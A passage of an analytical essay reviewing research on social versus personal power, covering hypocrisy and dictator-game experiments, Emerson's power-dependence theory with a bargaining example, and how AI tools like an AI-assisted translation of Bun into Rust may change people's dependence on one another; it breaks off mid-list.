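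| Students | Source of power | Act | High power: own act / other's act | Low power: own act / other's act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Playing a prime minister or a civil servant | Speeding on a quiet road when late | 7.63 / 6.33 | 7.23 / 7.33 |
| 88 | Recall task | Leaving spare-time earnings off a tax return | 7.57 / 6.63 | 6.84 / 7.70 |
| 42 | Word-search puzzle about power | Keeping an abandoned stolen bike | 4.43 / 2.93 | 3.16 / 4.70 |

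Students with high power went easier on themselves than on others in each experiment. Students with low power did not, and in the tax and bike experiments they were harder on themselves than on others. Lammers and colleagues had not expected this last result, which they called "hypercrisy".

No student rated both versions, so these experiments did not show any individual applying a double standard. They also had no neutral condition. The researchers think people tend towards hypocrisy by default. If they are right, a neutral group might have answered much like the high-power students, and the experiments would mainly show that powerlessness makes people less hypocritical.

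The groups were also very small. Even if powerful students favoured themselves by a large margin (d = 0.8) and powerless students treated themselves and others alike, an experiment with 42 students would detect this difference between the two groups only about one time in four. Since the predicted pattern appeared in every experiment, the true effect is probably smaller than the published one.

Some of the printed statistics don't fit the samples either. The main test in the bike experiment has 70 degrees of freedom, which should be slightly below the number of participants, but there were only 42. The p-value and effect size fit 42 students, so the 70 looks like a misprint. But in the tax experiment, the effect size fits about 72 students rather than 88, and the paper doesn't mention excluding anyone.

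### When power feels undeserved

The last experiment tested whether power makes people hypocritical only when they feel entitled to it. Lammers and colleagues asked 105 students to recall a time when they had or lacked power, and when this was either deserved or undeserved. The students then rated how acceptable it was to keep the stolen bike.

Students who recalled deserved power rated their own offence at 6.90 and another person's at 5.09. Students who recalled undeserved power rated their own lower, at 3.87, and another person's at 6.00. Students who recalled lacking power showed no clear difference between the two ratings, whether or not they thought their position was fair.

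The researchers conclude that power leads to hypocrisy only when people feel they have a right to it. A woman who runs a department because her uncle owns the firm may have as much control over her staff as any other head of department, but she may not feel entitled to lecture them. Another possible reason for her restraint is that, if she thinks her colleagues resent her, she may worry about what they say to her uncle. An undeserved position may therefore also make people feel less independent of others, which is a loss of personal power. With eight groups of about 13 students, the experiment is too small to settle much.

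### Influence, freedom or both

Each way of producing power in these experiments mixed the two kinds or left it unclear which one was at work.

- The prime ministers could direct the civil servants, and the civil servants had to take direction. The prime ministers therefore had more social power and more personal power.
- The recall task, as usual, compared having social power with lacking personal power.
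- The puzzle gave students no position at all. It was meant to bring the idea of power to mind, and power usually means power over others.

The questions that checked whether students felt powerful did not separate the two kinds either. Students rated how influential, leading, independent, dependent, unimportant and subordinate they felt, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score. "Influential" and "leading" describe social power, while "independent" and "dependent" describe personal power.

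Lammers and colleagues' explanation of hypocrisy is more helpful because its two halves seem to involve different kinds of power. They argue that powerful people judge others strictly because roles such as judge, teacher and police officer come with a right to lay down rules, which is social power. They also argue that powerful people are lenient with themselves because they worry less about disapproval, which normally keeps self-interest in check. Worrying less about disapproval is closer to personal power.

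Suppose, with invented numbers, that people without power rate everyone's offences at 5 out of 9. Suppose also that social power lowers people's ratings of others' offences by 1, and that personal power raises people's ratings of their own by 1.

| Position | Other people's offences | Own offences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Supervised manager | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Freelancer | 5 | 6 | 1 |
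| Indebted employee | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The manager and the freelancer are equally hypocritical on this measure, but the manager is hard on others and the freelancer is easy on himself. Their staff and clients would notice the difference, but a study that reported only the gap between how people judge others and how they judge themselves would not show it.

When Lammers and colleagues pooled the three experiments in the earlier table, power had a larger effect on how people judged others than on how they judged themselves. This is only weak evidence that social power matters more, because the students with high power probably also felt freer than those with low power.

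No published experiment appears to have compared social and personal power on hypocrisy. Lammers, Stoker and Stapel compared the two kinds directly, but on stereotyping and behavioural approach. Any claim that one kind makes people more hypocritical is therefore an inference from one of the theories, and the theories conflict.

If freedom from others makes people careless about them, the freelancer should be the most hypocritical, because he has no ties that would make him consider why someone broke a rule. If power over others corrupts people and personal control improves them, the supervised manager should be the most hypocritical, at least if the freelancer feels in control of his life. If both kinds of power work through the same sense of control, the ruler should be the most hypocritical.

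### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the hypocrisy experiments. Some later work bears on parts of them.

Lammers and colleagues took their measure of hypocrisy from Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno, who reported in 2007 that people forgive an offence more readily when a member of their own group commits it. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (Robertson and colleagues, 2024) repeated that study with 610 Americans and ran a version about political groups with another 606. FORRT lists the replication as failed on its *Moral Hypocrisy* page. Neither study involved power, but the failure is a reason to be careful with small studies of this type.

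The methods used to make people feel powerful may also be less dependable than they looked in 2010. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports preregistered studies in which neither the recall task nor a word-based task significantly changed how powerful people felt or how much they cared about their reputation. Lammers and colleagues, by contrast, had reported very large changes in felt power, equivalent to a d above 2.

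Other researchers have found that power can reduce cheating. In experiments from 2024 that they summarise for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Grigorios Lamprinakos and colleagues asked people to list either good or bad thoughts about cheating and then to recall having or lacking power. One group, online workers paid $0.70, could win up to $4 by reporting how many problems they had solved. Power made them exaggerate more if they had listed good thoughts about cheating, and less if they had listed bad ones.

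Lamprinakos and colleagues think that power makes people trust whatever they are already thinking. Galinsky and colleagues similarly argue that power lets people act on their own values. On this account, the Dutch students in the dice study cheated because cheating already seemed fairly harmless to them. But the 2024 experiments again used the recall task, so they can't show whether influence or freedom made people trust their thoughts.

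### Selfish choices with real money

Cislak and colleagues linked social power to exploitativeness, but they relied on people's descriptions of themselves. In economists' games, people instead get a chance to take real money.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, had 478 business students in Switzerland play a version of the dictator game. They picked 162 students at random as leaders, and each leader chose how to divide points, worth money, between himself and his followers. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Independently of the number of followers, some leaders had three options for dividing the points and others had a fourth, very selfish one.

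| Option | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Generous | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very selfish (some leaders only) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

Under both selfish options, the followers together lost 6 points for every 5 the leader gained. A hundred points were worth about $5.60, so the selfish option earned a leader an extra $2.80 and the very selfish one an extra $8.40.

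Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated this design in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019) with 149 leaders at another European university. The table gives the share of leaders who chose either selfish option. The figures for the 2015 experiment are estimates from its statistical model.

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
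| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

The extra option made leaders more selfish in both experiments. The extra followers did so only in 2015.

These experiments compare leaders who have different amounts of social power but the same personal power. Giurge and colleagues call the number of followers "power over" and the range of options "power to", terms that some psychologists use for social and personal power. But a leader's fourth option is a way of taking more from his followers, so it adds to his control over them without making him any freer of them. As in the standard dictator game, nobody could respond to the leaders' choices, so all the leaders had as much personal power as the game allowed.

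The experiments have problems even as evidence about social power, because the fourth option offers a bigger prize as well as more control. In the later experiment, 25 per cent of leaders with three options chose the selfish one. Of those with four options, 29 per cent chose the selfish one and another 22 per cent chose the very selfish one. The simplest explanation is that some students who would not take money from others for €2.50 would do it for €7.50.

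Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that adding followers reduces the harm to each one. When a leader takes the selfish option, a single follower loses 60 points, but three followers lose only 20 each. They compare this with politicians who raid public funds at little cost to each taxpayer. This is a realistic feature of power over many people, but it means that leaders with three followers may have been more selfish because the harm to each person looked small.

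### Leaders who broke their own rule

Bendahan and colleagues also ran a longer experiment, involving money, that comes close to testing hypocrisy. Before anyone knew who would lead, they asked students which option a responsible leader should choose. About 81 per cent said the default, 16 per cent the generous option and 3 per cent the selfish one. They then told everyone these results.

Next, 168 students each led one follower and chose among three options 15 times, in three stages of five rounds. In the second stage, 72 randomly selected leaders gained two more followers, and in the third they gained the very selfish option. The other 96 kept one follower and the same three options throughout.

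Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 81 per cent of those who gained power chose a selfish option at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53 per cent of those who did not. So gaining power made leaders more likely to break a standard they had set themselves.

The estimated share of leaders who chose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 per cent when they gained followers, though this rise was not quite statistically significant. It then rose to 39 per cent when they gained the very selfish option. Among the other leaders, it stayed at about 14 per cent.

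The experiment tests only one part of hypocrisy. Before they had power, students said what a responsible leader should do, so we can't tell whether power would have made them stricter with other leaders. Here too, no leader had to answer to anyone.

### How leaders reasoned

Giurge and colleagues tested whether power changes how people think about right and wrong. After leaders had learned their role and options, but before they divided the money, they read three dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain, and ranked the considerations that mattered most to them. Their score was the percentage of weight they gave to principles of justice and the common good, as opposed to self-interest, other people's approval or existing rules.

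Leaders with three followers scored about 6.6 points lower on principled reasoning than leaders with one (d of about 0.5), while the number of options made no clear difference. This is odd, because the number of options had changed behaviour and the number of followers had not. Giurge and colleagues report that having more followers slightly increased selfishness by making reasoning less principled, but they call this evidence "suggestive". The effect was no longer significant once they adjusted for things like age and gender.

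Their figures for selfish behaviour can also mislead. They scored the default as 1, the generous option as 2 and the selfish options as 3 and 4, which counts equal shares as more selfish than the default. The simple percentages avoid this problem.

Giurge and colleagues left 14 leaders out of their analysis because their sessions were so small that the students could probably work out who had been paired with whom. When they put those leaders back, the effect of the extra option was no longer significant, and they suggest that leaders may behave better if they can identify their followers. A leader whose followers can guess who he is also has to face them afterwards, so he is less free of them and has less personal power. Fourteen people are too few to show that this changes how leaders behave, but the result is a reason to test it.

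### Whether character protects people

According to Bendahan and colleagues, *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, a 2012 paper by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, found that people with a weak moral identity were more likely to act selfishly when they had power. Moral identity is how much being a moral person matters to someone's self-image.

Bendahan and colleagues expected something similar of honesty, which they measured with a personality questionnaire weeks before the longer experiment. More honest leaders started out less selfish, but gaining power increased selfishness about as much in them as in the others. Testosterone made more difference than honesty, and power increased selfishness most among leaders with high levels of it.

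The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes another experiment on testosterone, with 206 people. Half became the boss of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards, and the other half had equal control over the same task. Equal control is a better comparison than powerlessness, but people who share control have to take account of their partners, so the boss gained freedom as well as authority.

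Moral identity may predict behaviour best among people with a lot of personal power, because little else restrains them. A manager with a weak moral identity still has a director to fear, but a freelancer does not. Researchers could test this in the same experiment that separates the two kinds of power.

### An experiment on both outcomes

The experiment proposed for testing stereotyping, in which some participants have workers and some have a supervisor, would also work here with several changes.

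Every participant should have the same chance to take €5 from a stranger, which would cost the stranger €6. Participants with workers could also take €5 from a worker, at the same cost to the worker. If they took more often from the worker than from the stranger, power over a particular person would matter. If they took from both more often than participants without workers took from the stranger, having power would have changed how they treat people in general.

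The supervisor should see only some of a participant's choices, so that if supervision reduces selfishness, researchers can tell why. Supervised participants who behave well only when watched are avoiding punishment, while those who also behave well in private have changed in some deeper way, or at least formed a habit.

To test hypocrisy, researchers should have participants judge an act that they also have a chance to commit. Participants would roll dice in private for lottery tickets, and rate how acceptable it would be for a stranger to report too many and for they themselves to do so. Half would give the ratings before rolling and half afterwards, in case thinking about the rule makes people follow it. The researchers should report the two ratings and the number of tickets separately, since the gap alone isn't enough to distinguish the manager from the freelancer.

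If each person rolled only once, luck would add so much noise that detecting a five-ticket difference between people with and without one kind of power would take about 525 people in each group. If everyone rolled ten times and reported each result, luck would add only about a third as much noise. Testing whether having both kinds of power is worse than the two effects added together would take about four times as many people as testing for a simple difference of the same size.

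## Whether freedom from others leads to power over them

A freelancer who can turn down any client has personal power. This freedom mostly affects him unless it turns into social power, which also affects the people who deal with him. He might come to want power over others, feel that he has it, or have it without wanting or noticing it. The evidence is different for each of these possibilities.

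### What people want power for

Van Dijke and Poppe (2006) thought that people mainly want to reduce other people's power over them. Writers on power have often claimed that people naturally want to control others, but *Striving for personal power as a basis for social power dynamics* argued that this claim has little theory behind it.

*The pursuit of power* (2006), a blog post, summarises their experiment. Hundreds of students took turns with a partner, really a computer, to decide how much to invest in shares. Each side set an upper and a lower limit on what the other could invest. Some students had more control over their partner than the partner had over them, some had less, and the rest had equal control.

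Afterwards, the students consistently said they would like more control over their own investments in future, but not over their partner's. Many who had been more powerful than their partner even wanted less power over them. How much the two sides had agreed about the investments made no difference.

This result is hard to explain if people enjoy control for its own sake. But the students only stated a wish, and some may have been embarrassed to ask for power over a fellow student. Controlling the partner would also have been pointless for anyone with no stake in how the partner's shares did.

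Lammers and colleagues took the argument further in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, which reports nine studies they ran in Europe, the United States and India. A powerful position can offer both influence over others and freedom from them, so people could want it for either reason. If they want it for the influence, those who see power as influence should want it most, and gaining influence should reduce people's desire for power. If they want it for the freedom, the same should hold for seeing power as freedom and for gaining freedom.

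The results favoured freedom over influence as the reason people want power. People who experienced power as freedom wanted it more, while experiencing it as influence made no difference. Gaining freedom also reduced people's desire for power, but gaining influence did not. Inesi and colleagues had similarly found that having choice can reduce the desire for power.

Some of the nine studies measured feelings of freedom and influence and tested which feeling statistically accounted for the desire for power. Others changed the feelings directly, which provides stronger evidence.

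However, the method may have favoured freedom in at least two of the studies. Participants in these studies recalled being free to control their own fate, not being free to do so, trying to influence or control other people, or not trying to. Someone who remembers trying to influence people may remember failing. Leach and colleagues later published how much influence and freedom these participants felt, on seven-point scales:

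| Sample | Felt influence: recalled trying to influence others / not trying | Felt freedom: recalled being free / not being free |
|---|---|---|
| United States (205 people) | 4.94 / 2.73 | 5.98 / 1.98 |
| India (181 people) | 5.18 / 4.75 | 5.75 / 4.09 |

The prompts about freedom changed how free people felt by about 3.6 standard deviations in the American sample and 1.1 in the Indian sample. The prompts about influence changed how influential people felt by about 1.9 and 0.4, respectively. Because the freedom prompts were about twice as strong or more in both samples, an experiment like this gives freedom a better chance than influence of affecting anything else, including how much power people want.

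If Lammers and colleagues are right, free people should want less power over others than people who lack freedom. Stavrova (2023) similarly argues in *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it* that power may attract people who distrust others because it would make them less dependent on others.

Wanting freedom can still lead someone to take control of others, because many jobs come with both. A teacher may apply to be head of her school only because she dreads working under the other candidate. If she gets the job, she avoids having that person as her boss, but she also takes charge of forty people.

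### People who pay for control alone

In *The Allures of Power*, an economics working paper, Gidseg (2025) tested whether people still want control over others when it brings them no freedom. Participants played in pairs, and each started with $12.30. One player could spend up to $2 for the right to change her partner's earnings, and the more she spent, the more she could change them. For example, if each dollar bought a change of up to $3 in either direction, a player who spent $1 would keep $11.30 and could set her partner's earnings anywhere from $9.30 to $15.30.

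The partner had no decisions to make, so the active player knew exactly what she would earn whether or not she bought power, and buying it could only cost her money. The price varied between rounds. In some rounds she could only raise her partner's earnings, and in others she could only lower them.

Gidseg sorted the participants into four types by what they did:

| Type | Behaviour | Share of participants |
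|---|---|---|
| Capricious | Raised the partner's earnings at least once and lowered them at least once | 37% |
| Benevolent | Bought power and never lowered the partner's earnings | 28% |
| Selfish | Bought power once or never | 24% |
| Malevolent | Bought power and never raised the partner's earnings | 10% |

About a third of the selfish type bought power once, so roughly 84 per cent of all participants paid for it at least once. Many of these people may simply have cared what their partner earned, so Gidseg tested this by having participants play the same game for worthless points. Many spent as much on control over the points as on control over money. They also often bought a wider range of options than they used. She concludes that many people value the options themselves.

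People may instead have spent a few cents on worthless points out of boredom, since buying power was the main thing to do in the experiment. The power also lacked the burdens of a real position, because the partner could not complain or answer back. Even so, these results count against the strong claim that people want power only to be free. Many people seem to have some desire for control, and gaining freedom may make it easier to act on that desire, even if freedom does not strengthen it.

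### Whether free people feel influential

Leach and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of power go together in people's experience. They expected control over others to bring freedom, and people who lack freedom to lack influence. But they also expected that people could have freedom without influence over others. They combined data from 298 new participants with data from 498 people in the 2009 experiment and in the American and Indian studies above.

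The table compares how much influence and freedom participants felt in different kinds of remembered episode. A positive g means people who recalled the episode named first felt more influence or freedom.

| Feeling | Episodes compared | g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Being free / controlling others | −1.03 (−1.76 to −0.30) |
| Influence | Being free / being under others' control | 0.44 (0.22 to 0.66) |
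| Influence | Being free / neutral | 0.29 (−0.72 to 1.31) |
| Influence | Being under others' control / neutral | −0.60 (−0.97 to −0.23) |
| Influence | Not controlling others / being under others' control | 0.18 (−0.13 to 0.49) |
| Freedom | Controlling others / being free | −0.70 (−1.29 to −0.11) |
| Freedom | Controlling others / neutral | −0.09 (−0.69 to 0.51) |
| Freedom | Controlling others / not controlling others | 0.15 (−0.47 to 0.77) |
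| Freedom | Controlling others / being under others' control | 1.41 (0.78 to 2.04) |
| Freedom | Not controlling others / being under others' control | 1.13 (0.32 to 1.94) |

(The published interval for 0.44 starts at 0.44, which must be a misprint. The test statistic implies 0.22.)

People who recalled being under someone's control felt less influential than people who recalled a shopping trip, and about as uninfluential as people who recalled having no control over anyone. So a lack of freedom went with a lack of influence. The reverse was not true, because those who recalled having no control over others still felt much freer than those who recalled being controlled.

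Recalling being free did not clearly make people feel more influential than a neutral group. The estimate of 0.29 combines two samples with opposite results. In the 2009 experiment, people who recalled being free felt more influential than the neutral group (6.38 against 5.02 on a nine-point scale). Among the new participants, they felt slightly less influential (3.61 against 4.09). The interval around the combined estimate is wide enough to include both a large effect and no effect.

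The instructions may explain why the samples differ. The 2009 instructions asked people to recall a time when "you personally had power" and were independent of others, and the word "power" may have led them to remember being in charge of something. The later instructions left out that word and asked for a time when people did not depend on anyone else's actions. If this explanation is right, the later result is the better guide to what freedom alone feels like.

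The link between lacking freedom and lacking influence may also come partly from the memories people choose. Someone asked to remember being under another person's control will probably think of an exam, a strict parent or a landlord. He is less likely to think of his job as a middle manager, where he controlled a team but was himself under a director's control.

Leach and colleagues were surprised to find that people who recalled controlling others felt no freer than the neutral group, though much freer than people who recalled being controlled. The researchers suggest that gaining influence can restore lost freedom but cannot make a person as free as independence does.

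### The student survey

Leach and colleagues then surveyed 266 undergraduates, 230 of them women, to see whether the pattern appeared without the recall task. The students' sense of power over others correlated with their sense of control over their own lives at 0.21, so each accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in the other.

The researchers expected the link to be stronger among people with little power. They tested this with quantile regression, which estimates a link separately for low and high scorers. The least influential students felt more influential if they had more control over their lives, but among the most influential students, more control made little difference.

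This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The link was statistically significant mostly among low scorers, but that does not prove that it differed between groups. The survey also measured personal control, not personal power, and it measured social power with the Personal Sense of Power Scale.

Kim and May used scales that separate the two kinds of power better. Among 275 American undergraduates, their measures of social and personal power were almost uncorrelated (0.01), though the correlation varied across their other samples. In their recall experiment, remembering freedom did not make people feel more able to control others, and remembering control over others did not make people feel significantly freer. Unlike Leach and colleagues, they found no sign that a lack of freedom makes people feel less influential. This may be because their questions were about people's power in general,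 and a single memory is unlikely to change whether someone thinks that "People take orders from me".

Leach and colleagues also cite mixed findings from research on relationships and families. In couples, a partner who becomes more independent may also become more influential. But people with more autonomy have less desire to impose on their partner and are less forceful in conflicts with strangers. Children whose parents give them extreme freedom are more likely to bully others, but so are children of very authoritarian parents.

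### Why influence may not feel like freedom

Leach and colleagues suggest that influence brings responsibility and scrutiny along with discretion. A new manager can decide more things, but she also has to look after her staff, justify her decisions and pass her own appraisals. If her obligations grow as fast as her discretion, she will feel no freer than before.

A possible exception comes from the last of the nine studies by Lammers and colleagues, which gave some indication that rank does bring freedom at the very top of an organisation, where nobody higher up can evaluate or control a person. So the relationship may hold only for a few people, and student samples would miss it.

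Leach and colleagues asked people, most of them about twenty years old, about episodes they remembered. They did not follow anyone through a promotion, so the research is indirect evidence for the claim the University of Kent used to publicise it, that moving up at the office does not make people feel freer.

If the explanation is right, some people seek senior positions because they expect power to make them free, and then find that it does not. Leach and colleagues think the freest powerful people, such as tyrants and "fat cat" bankers, come to mind most easily, which would make power seem to bring more freedom than it usually does.

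### Emerson's theory of dependence

How powerful people feel is an imperfect guide to what they can make others do. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) based his theory of power on what each side needs from the other, not on how powerful either feels. He held that power belongs to a relationship, not to a person, so it makes no sense to say that someone has power without saying over whom.

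Dependence in Emerson's theory again combines need with a lack of alternatives. Power is the amount of resistance that one person could overcome in the other. His central rule is that one side's power equals the other side's dependence:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

The difference between the two is A's power advantage.

Emerson illustrates the theory with two children, a boy and a girl, who have only each other to play with. They depend on each other equally, so they take turns. Then a third child moves in nearby and makes friends with the girl. She now needs the boy less, but he needs her as much as before. Emerson predicts that she will slowly come to dominate him. She will be unavailable more often, he will say yes to her proposals more often, and both will get used to the pattern without any of the children having to understand what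 is happening.

The girl in this example has gained personal power, since she no longer needs one particular friend. By Emerson's rule, her power over the boy has not grown, because it equals his dependence on her, which has not changed. But his power no longer cancels out hers, so he can no longer hold her back.

Emerson briefly reports two experiments that support parts of his theory. People conformed less to a group if other groups would accept them. When people formed coalitions, they gave the greatest rewards to the member who depended on the coalition least. So less dependent people were harder to influence and got better terms from partners who needed them.

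### A bargaining example

Bargaining over money makes it possible to put numbers on dependence. Suppose that Ana draws, Ben prints, and together they can make a calendar that earns 100. If they cannot agree how to split it, each falls back on an outside option, which is the best they could get without the other. A common rule, a simple case of the solution that John Nash gave to the bargaining problem in 1950, is that each side gets its outside option plus half of what is left. If Ana's option is a and Ben's is b:

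Ana's share = a + (100 − a − b) / 2 = 50 + (a − b) / 2

Ben's share = b + (100 − a − b) / 2 = 50 − (a − b) / 2

| Ana's option | Ben's option | Left to divide | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 95 | 10 | none | 95 (no deal) | 10 (no deal) |

At first neither can earn much alone, and they split the money equally. Then another printer offers Ana work worth 40. She still makes the calendar with Ben, but he now has to give her 65. The offer makes her freer of Ben and changes what he will agree to. A person's outside option can also improve when she saves money, finds another client or uses an AI system to do work she used to need a colleague for.

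If Ben's option also rises to 40, they go back to an equal split. Both are freer than at the start, but neither can use this freedom against the other, because in the formula only the difference between their options affects the shares.

If Ana's option rises to 95, they make no deal, because Ben can offer her at most 90 without doing worse than he would alone. Ana is freer than before, but she has lost all her leverage over Ben because he has nothing to offer that she would accept. He is much worse off than when they shared the work, but she does not control him and has no reason to make demands of him.

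Freedom therefore gives the freer side leverage when the other side still needs the deal. That leverage can shrink suddenly. Ana would get 89.5 of the 100 if her option were worth 89, but she would leave if it were worth more than 90.

The rule agrees with Emerson's theory. Suppose that Ana's option has just risen to 40 but she and Ben still split the money equally. If the deal fell through, Ana would lose 10 and Ben would lose 40. These losses measure how much each depends on the other, so Ana has a power advantage of 30. Ben would rather concede something than lose her. Every unit he concedes reduces his loss from a break and increases hers. After he has conceded 15, the split is 65 to 35, each would lose 25, and neither has an advantage.

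Before Ana had her new option, she and Ben would each have lost 40 from a break. Her freedom reduced her dependence to 10 but left Ben's at 40. In the same way, the third child made the girl less dependent but didn't change the boy's dependence.

### When an outside option does not help

A serious objection to the rule is that Ana would not leave a deal worth 50 for one worth 40. If Ben knows this, he can refuse to pay her more, and her option is useless until it is worth more than 50. If it were worth 60, he would have to give her 60 to keep her.

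The right account depends on what Ana can do while they negotiate. If she can earn from her other work in the meantime, she loses less from delay than Ben does, and he has a reason to concede. If she can take the other work only by leaving Ben for good, the objection holds. The freelancer with a year's rent in the bank can wait, so he is in a better position than one with a single mediocre offer that expires on Friday. The second freelancer is free to leave, but he may get nothing extra by mentioning the offer.

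For an outside offer to help Ana bargain with Ben, he also has to know about it and believe it's real. She may even get a better deal by inventing an offer. So what people believe about each other's freedom can matter as much as the freedom itself.

### How the weaker side can respond

Emerson argues that unequal relationships are unstable, because the stronger side's demands give the weaker side a reason to change things. His theory allows four ways to restore the balance, which Ben could use as follows:

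- He could lose interest in calendars, so that he wants less from Ana.
- He could find another illustrator.
- He could give Ana something she comes to value, such as her name on the cover. Emerson thinks that groups often hold on to valued members in this way, by giving them status.
- He could join with the other printers, so that Ana cannot play them off against each other. Emerson gives the example of workers who organise against an employer.

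Only some of these restore equality by making Ana less free. If Ben finds another illustrator, both become freer, as when both options were worth 40. But if the printers act together, Ana loses the option that gave her the advantage.

How long Ana's leverage lasts therefore depends on whether Ben can do any of these things. The boy in Emerson's example can make friends with the third child, and the three then need each other equally. People who can borrow from only one lender are worse off because they cannot start a bank, though Emerson expects them to welcome a new one.

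### Why feelings and bargaining positions differ

The recall data match the theory for people who lack freedom. Ben has to accept Ana's terms because his options are poor, and people who remembered being under someone's control also felt that they had little influence. The data and the theory differ for people with more freedom than usual. Leach and colleagues found no clear gain in felt influence for them, but in the bargaining example Ana gets 15 more than before.

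One reason is that many memories of freedom involve nobody who needs anything. Someone who remembers travelling alone for a month was free of other people, but no one like Ben was on the trip. Her position was more like Ana's when Ana's option was worth 95, so she would accurately report that she had little influence over anyone.

Another reason is that researchers asked participants only about their own freedom. Leverage depends on the difference between two people's options. Students mostly deal with other students who are about as free as they are, so a student can have a lot of freedom without having an advantage over anyone she knows.

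People may also have influence without noticing it. Emerson defines power as a potential that appears only when someone makes a demand the other side would rather refuse, so a person who never makes such a demand may not know she has power. Ana may think 65 is simply the fair price of her drawings, although Ben has paid her more only because she could leave. She would then describe herself on a questionnaire as free but not influential.

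Freedom from others may also take time to become power over them. The recall task covers one episode, but Emerson's children settle into their new pattern gradually. Someone who becomes financially independent in March may have no more influence over her colleagues that week than before, but much more by December, after several of them have given way to her.

A person can gain power over others without wanting it. If Lammers and colleagues are right about why people want power, Ana may be content once she no longer needs Ben and have no wish to run his business. But she can still ask for more money, a later deadline and better paper, and as long as Ben needs her more than she needs him, he will probably agree.

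## Which kind of power AI gives the person who uses it

Ana became less dependent on Ben because another printer offered her work. AI systems may make people less dependent on one another in a similar way, by doing things people used to need help with. A person's AI-granted capability is what they can do with AI that they couldn't do before, or could do only with other people's help. People disagree about whether this capability is personal power, social power or something else, and much of the disagreement already appears in an argument about making people cleverer.

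### The dispute over enhanced people

Some people who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone would rather make humans more intelligent than build AI that acts on its own. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025), who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), argues for this approach. tsvibt thinks that humanity lacks the ideas it needs to make AI safe, that cleverer people are more likely to have them, and that people with more ability can better look after themselves, their families and their society. tsvibt also cites the support of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping AI development. But enhancement is slow, and *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website for the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, answers "No". They favour enhancement, but only alongside restraint on AI.

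tsvibt also uses an argument called the reversal test. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would make the world safer. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help.

Critics answer that power corrupts. *Should Humans Become Super-intelligent Machines?*, a set of slides about moving human minds into computers, warns that people would want the power of superintelligence but "have selfish values". The slides also predict more inequality, because the highest IQ is only about twice the average, while the largest computers are about 100,000 times as powerful as an average one. In online debates, some critics say that cruel people with superhuman abilities would be worse than an AI that was indifferent to us.

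tsvibt, in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects arguments against enhancement, without accepting all of them. One answers the reversal test. Our laws and customs have adapted to people of roughly the present intelligence, so the present level may be special after all. Society might find it harder to persuade much cleverer people, notice their mistakes or punish them. The first of them might form a close group that the public trusts too much. And a higher IQ may not bring wisdom. tsvibt compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

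A different reply is that capability is not power over anyone. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, not because he can out-think everyone. The article also cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well it does. If so, much of the benefit of intelligence goes to the people around the intelligent person. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* draws a similar distinction, borrowed from a fantasy novel, between inherent power, which is part of a person, and granted power, which other people lend or give.

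The reply is convincing about social power. A woman who wakes up with 30 more IQ points does not have more employees. But several of the critics' worries are about personal power. If others can no longer persuade her, catch her mistakes or punish her, she is freer from their influence, whether or not anyone obeys her. Personal power can be inherent, as when she repairs her own car, or granted, as when her boss lets her choose her hours.

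The critics' evidence also has a gap. Most experiments on whether power corrupts studied control over others, so they provide little evidence about someone who has become more capable but controls nobody.

tsvibt thinks that if only a few people could use an empowering technology, a badly behaved minority might capture it and escape regulation, or the few with access might start to behave badly. If everyone could use it, the majority would also be better able to restrain wrongdoers. Similarly, in the bargaining example, Ana's better option gave her an advantage over Ben only until he had one as good.

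tsvibt's main method of enhancement, changing or selecting the genes of future children, would take a generation to produce clever adults. AI gives adults new capabilities now, so the same questions arise sooner for its users.

### Doing without other people's help

AI arguably gives its users personal power because it can make them less dependent on other people. A pensioner who can't follow official letters needs her nephew to explain them, so she puts up with his views on how she spends her money. If an AI system explains the letters well enough, she can tell him to stop. He then has less power over her, though she has gained no power over anyone else.

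A much larger example comes from software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used AI to translate Bun, a large program that runs software written in JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. People download Bun more than 22 million times a month. Sumner wrote the first version himself in a year. Zig leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory, and as a result Bun kept crashing and leaking memory. Rust rejects many memory mistakes before a program can run.

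By 2026 Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year to translate it, with no time for other improvements. He says he and his colleagues would never have done this and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time.

Instead he ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days in May 2026, using Anthropic's AI model Claude:

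1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. He tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files.
3. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and another made corrections.
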